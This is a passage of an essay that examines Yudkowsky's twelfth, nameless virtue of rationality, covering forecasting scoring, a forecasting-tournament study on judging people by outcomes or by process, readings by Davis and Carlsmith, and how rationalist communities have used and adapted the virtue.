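In "Rationality is Systematized Winning" (2009), Yudkowsky complains that people took his slogan, "Rationalists should win", to mean that anyone who declared themselves a rationalist would get everything they wanted without effort. He had meant to warn people who keep losing and console themselves with how reasonable they have been. He argues that if a supposedly irrational rival beats you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you think is rational. He quotes his 2006 line about propriety and says he meant the same thing by the slogan. The earlier line is stricter, though, because there he condemns even a single wrong answer.

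Some commenters objected that a rational person can only maximize expected results, because actual results depend partly on luck. One reply was that people then defend their failed plans by saying that the expected performance was great, though that defense is sometimes correct.

Forecasting shows how much difference luck makes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 70 percent chance, and 70 percent of them happen. Her probabilities are as good as they could be without knowing more about each event, but she still misses three times in ten. A common scoring rule squares the difference between her probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. She gets 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. A rival who says 100 percent every time gets 0 when the event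 happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.30.

Her method is better, but on any one event the rival has a 70 percent chance of scoring better. The rival is still ahead about 15 percent of the time after ten independent events, and less than 1 percent of the time after fifty.

So switching to her rival's method after one miss would be a mistake. But if she has done worse than him over fifty forecasts, it is much harder to believe that 70 percent was sensible, and the line about propriety is roughly right. In 2023 Yudkowsky reworded his slogan more cautiously, calling a person's current winnings a sanity check on how rational they can claim to have been. Even that check works badly for someone who has made only a few big decisions, or who started with much less than the people they compare themselves with.

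### Judging forecasters by their results

Even if results are a good test of a method, people may not think better when they are judged by their results. Many researchers had advised holding people accountable for how they reach a decision instead, because they worried that judging outcomes makes people anxious, less thoughtful and more likely to stick with failing projects. Most of the evidence came from single laboratory sessions, which gave participants little time to learn.

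Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran a longer experiment inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). Over ten months in 2014 and 2015, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The researchers gave them guidelines for good forecasting, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups, judging one only on accuracy, one only on process, and a hybrid group on both equally.

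Half of the process score came from things that accurate forecasters had done in earlier years, such as updating often and clicking on news stories. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the guidelines.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them with a squared-error penalty that runs from 0 to 2. Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. The accuracy group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The accuracy group's lead over the process group was larger on questions that opened later in the season. The differences between groups were smaller when forecasters were scored individually, and by that measure the researchers found no significant gap between the accuracy and hybrid groups.

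This result modestly supports the general advice to focus on the answer. It also looks a little like a lost purpose, because the process group earned points for habits that had accompanied accuracy in the past, not for accuracy itself. They can't simply have padded their totals, though, since the researchers didn't tell them exactly which actions counted. Chang and colleagues think people judged on accuracy felt freer to experiment and drop what wasn't working.

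The rules were still useful. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate. The process group also explained its forecasts better. Its written reasons led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the accuracy group, and in every group about 85 percent of these changes were improvements. So a forecaster who can show that she acted with propriety may help other people reach the right answer even when her own was wrong.

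The tournament suited learning from results unusually well, since it had many questions, definite answers and feedback about three times a month. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the tournament study, examines less favorable conditions. On highly random or politically charged tasks, holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments and sometimes made them worse. When results are that random, even fifty may be too few to tell a good method from a lucky one.

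## How readers have understood and used it

Yudkowsky didn't name his twelfth virtue, so readers who summarize the essay have to decide what to call it. An old LessWrong wiki page, *Virtues of rationality*, gives each virtue a one-line gloss, and the last is "The map is not the territory?" (question mark in the original). The question mark could be a joke about the naming argument, but the gloss for precision is "See above", so probably nobody spent long on the list.

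The gloss is partly right, since a standard of reasoning is itself a map and may be wrong. But people can agree that their beliefs differ from the world and then do nothing about it. On a newer page, LessWrong editors describe the virtue as "seeking truth and not the virtues for themselves", which is better because it gives the reader something to do. It still omits the possibility that the reader is mistaken about what seeking truth involves. The Great Teacher's pupil could sincerely say that he was seeking it. One reader's summary calls the virtue "Intention" and explains it as striking naturally and with purpose, which keeps the image of the swordsman but omits truth as the aim.

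The virtue also has a page on LessWrong and on its sister site for AI research, the Alignment Forum. Editors last updated the Alignment Forum page, *Twelfth Virtue (the)*, in May 2025. It consists of two introductory sentences followed by the passage itself. Quoting the passage preserves the warnings that the short versions cut, but the page won't help a reader who finds the passage puzzling.

### Something to protect

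In *Something to Protect* (2008), Yudkowsky himself offers another reading, that the virtue works only for people who want something else more than they want to be rational. He compares Western comics, where heroes get their powers and then look for a use for them, with Japanese fiction, where characters draw their power from having someone to protect. Yudkowsky thinks reasoners develop in the same order as the Japanese characters, starting with something they want to protect.

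Yudkowsky repeats the story of the Great Teacher and asks what could make the pupil give up his conception of rationality. Pride won't, because a pupil who has prided himself on believing the Teacher even when that was hard would have to admit that his sacrifices were for nothing. Yudkowsky says he grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational, but this belief took him no further than what others had taught him, and he improved only once he had something terribly important to do.

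His main example is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90 percent chance of saving 500, with a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many people think the certain option is the rational choice. If your daughter is one of the 500 and you don't know which, she has an 80 percent chance of living with the certain option and a 90 percent chance with the gamble. If you care about her more than about looking rational, you will probably do the arithmetic and take the gamble.

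Commenters pointed out that comparing the numbers doesn't always show which option is better. If the 500 were the last people alive, the gamble would carry a 10 percent risk of human extinction, and the certain option would look much better. The correction is fair, but it doesn't affect the point about motive.

The daughter changes the parent's mind before anyone has lived or died, so the parent has not learned from a result. When a reader asked whether a cause was supposed to provide feedback, Yudkowsky replied that he probably wouldn't know for another ten years whether he had succeeded at his own. He wanted a cause to provide a motive stronger than the small fears that keep people thinking as they always have, such as the fear of what others will say. Such a motive can make the pupil willing to look up at the sky, though he still has to do it.

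Zack M. Davis started a LessWrong tag page on the same theme, *Something To Protect*, which has a simpler argument. Davis asks what stops people from cheating when their beliefs or plans fail, for instance by saying "Well, I meant to do that". Nothing stops people who only want a certificate of rationality, since they can plead that they did everything the Great Teacher told them to do. People with something to protect will ask what they have been doing wrong, because that plea won't save what they are protecting.

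This is a good argument against wanting the certificate, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a great cause. Someone who is curious about the color of the sky can't knowingly satisfy that curiosity by cheating either. This matters because some readers have no cause. One asked under Yudkowsky's essay whether he was doomed, since nothing was desperately important to him and Yudkowsky had said people can't just pick something. The reply offered no method, because its writer's own cause "just fell into my lap". Another reader had been returning to the essay for about seven years and still hadn't found a cause.

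A third commenter called the whole idea terrible. He wrote that if you value something above rationality, you will discard rationality whenever the two conflict, and that most people already do this. Yudkowsky's essay contains an answer. He would let the cause overrule a favorite technique but not the facts, since he says you should never deliberately believe a useful falsehood, however much you profess to love usefulness.

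That rule is right, but people don't get it from caring about the cause. The parents of a sick child have a strong reason to find out which treatment works and an equally strong wish to believe that the one they have already chosen works. The more they love the child, the stronger both become. They also need to care about the truth for its own sake, and Yudkowsky writes that nobody becomes an adept rationalist without doing so.

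### Carlsmith and the true goal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on this reading in *Loving a world you don't trust* (2024). It is the last essay in a series that mostly warns against seeking too much control in an age of very capable AI. Carlsmith worries that he has praised receptivity, or yin, so much that he has undersold its active opposite, yang. To correct this he praises "black", which in his scheme of colors, loosely based on the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, stands for power and effectiveness. (A commenter who grew up speaking Chinese found this jarring, since yang literally means the sun.)

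Carlsmith writes that black is the color of the void, which he describes as the virtue that takes you beyond your map, "past the performance of effort", and on to what you are really trying to achieve. He connects it with being serious, and so with having something to protect, because he thinks people are serious mainly when something is at stake. When people say they care about helping others but don't seem to mind whether their help works, he suspects they lack this virtue.

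Yudkowsky's 2006 passage is about someone who follows the wrong rules in good faith. Carlsmith's phrase about performing effort is a useful addition because it also covers people who go through the motions. The university student who plans to forget the course after the exam is closer to Carlsmith's case than the Teacher's pupil is.

Carlsmith also changes the goal. In the lines he quotes from 2006, Yudkowsky tells reasoners to carry the map through to reflecting the territory, so they succeed when the map is accurate. Carlsmith's void is aimed at something a person wants to achieve in the world. This brings the virtue closer to Musashi's version and restores the role of an enemy, which Yudkowsky had left out. Carlsmith finds an enemy, death, in Yudkowsky's essay about his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen. Yudkowsky writes there that he has now seen the face of the enemy.

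Anger at death can keep a person working on medicine for decades, but it can also make a bad cure look promising, which is the danger of starting with a target in mind. Carlsmith partly guards against this by insisting that black requires seeing the difference between truth and falsehood.

He does not want people to live by black alone. Most of the essay is about attitudes such as love, loyalty and forgiveness, which he thinks people can have towards a world they don't trust. He writes that you may need to carry bear spray, but you don't have to see the bear's eyes as dead. You can love your five-year-old son without letting him handle your finances. He thinks the right mixture of yin and yang depends on the case.

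The virtue as Yudkowsky wrote it in 2006 already contains some of the yin. Looking at the sky and accepting whatever color it is is a receptive act, and under the virtue of lightness Yudkowsky tells readers to let the evidence blow them about like a leaf. Carlsmith's picture of the void suits someone who has to act on a belief better than someone who is still forming one.

### Flashcards, revisions and a song

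Most other uses are minor. In a LessWrong discussion of which rationality skills people can teach, someone alluded to Musashi's advice on cutting, and another reader asked for the reference because the site had built up so much lore. Others supplied the quotation and named "Twelve Virtues" as a likely source.

Another reader condensed the essay and made flashcards from it. A critic tried ten of them and asked what anyone gains from knowing that empiricism is the sixth virtue. The reader who made them replied that people don't have time to work the virtues out from first principles in the middle of an argument, but they can check whether they are violating one they have memorized. That seems sensible for evenness or humility, but it works less well for the twelfth virtue, because practicing that virtue means checking the very standards you have memorized.

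A LessWrong group in Columbus, Ohio, took that instruction literally and used the Great Teacher passage as its license to revise the list. As Gleb Tsipursky reports, the members first chose a purpose, which was to find the virtues that would best motivate people to become more rational. They then proposed replacing perfectionism with "improvement". Some of them had found that hunting for their own flaws felt bad enough to make them avoid doing it. A further proposal made argument part of a broader virtue of community. (Another writer guesses that the rationalist community today would give argument at least eight of the twelve places.)

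This is a fair application of the twelfth virtue, because the members compared a rule with what happened when they followed it. But the test was weak. Tsipursky tried the changes on himself for a few weeks, and a virtue that feels better to practice may also be less useful for finding errors.

An admirer of the essay, probably Daniel Böttger, turned it into verse for occasions like the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering that rationalists hold. The verse can be sung to the tune of "Amazing Grace" or "House of the Rising Sun". It is on the site of *Seven Secular Sermons*, a poetry and meditation project that the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki credits to Böttger. He gave the nameless virtue the final stanza but wondered whether it should be a chorus after each of the other eleven, as a reminder that it comes before them. The chorus would suit Yudkowsky's meaning better, because singers would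 return to the purpose after every technique.

### The mystical style

A reader on LessWrong asked how Yudkowsky picked the twelve virtues, why they come in this order, and whether any studies show that they improve thinking more than other virtues would. Another reader replied that the essay summarizes the mood of Yudkowsky's later blog posts, which contain the arguments, and that the order was probably an artistic choice. The first reader accepted that the essay was meant to be poetic and inspiring, but felt that it asked for a leap of faith without showing the steps in between.

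The reply gets the order wrong, since Yudkowsky wrote the essay before the posts. He did supply many of the steps later, but someone who reads only the essay can't tell which lines have an argument behind them.

Readers disagreed most about the line that all techniques are one technique. In the comments on the flashcards, one reader called it false. A defender took it to mean that the techniques share a goal. Another compared it to a saying about the board game Go, that beginners see stones, intermediate players see tactics, and experts see only stones again. The critic answered with chess research showing that experts remember positions from real games far better than amateurs do, but are barely better when the pieces are placed at random. Experts must therefore be seeing more patterns than beginners, whereas the saying suggests they see fewer. This evidence fits Yudkowsky's idea that practice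 makes good moves feel natural, but it doesn't support the idea that the techniques merge into one, so the defender's more modest reading is the better one.

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's general style, another commenter said that the Zen phrasing had put him off until he saw how persuasive it made the writing. He admitted that it would make any teaching more persuasive, even a wrong one, but thought rationalists should keep using it as long as their opponents do. This is a poor defense of a passage about not trusting teachers, though it might justify the phrasing in a recruiting leaflet. Readers who accept the virtue because of how it sounds repeat the pupil's mistake, and Musashi had already warned against confusing bewilderment with the void.

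### How far it has spread

Many people in the rationalist community admire the essay as a whole. The hosts of a rationalist podcast, The Bayesian Conspiracy, spent most of a nearly two-hour episode on it in December 2025 (*The 12 Virtues of Rationality, with Alex and David*) and called the virtues the heart of their tradition. The episode's description doesn't single out the twelfth virtue.

People praise the essay more than they discuss it. In one copy of LessWrong's *Virtues* page, the essay has 369 points and 13 comments, while a 2011 post about the virtue of scholarship has 331 points and 155 comments. The comparison is rough because Yudkowsky first published the essay on his own site.

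Little has been written directly about the twelfth virtue. Most of it is reprints, short explanations and comments, and Yudkowsky's later essays. Among other writers, Carlsmith makes the most developed use of it, but he spends only a few paragraphs on it.

"Rationalists should win" has spread much further, and Davis opens his tag text with it. Not every use of the slogan can be credited to the twelfth virtue, since Yudkowsky popularized it through his later posts on Newcomb's problem and winning. In both the slogan and the virtue, he tells people to care about results more than propriety, but someone can learn the slogan without ever hearing that their idea of winning might be wrong.
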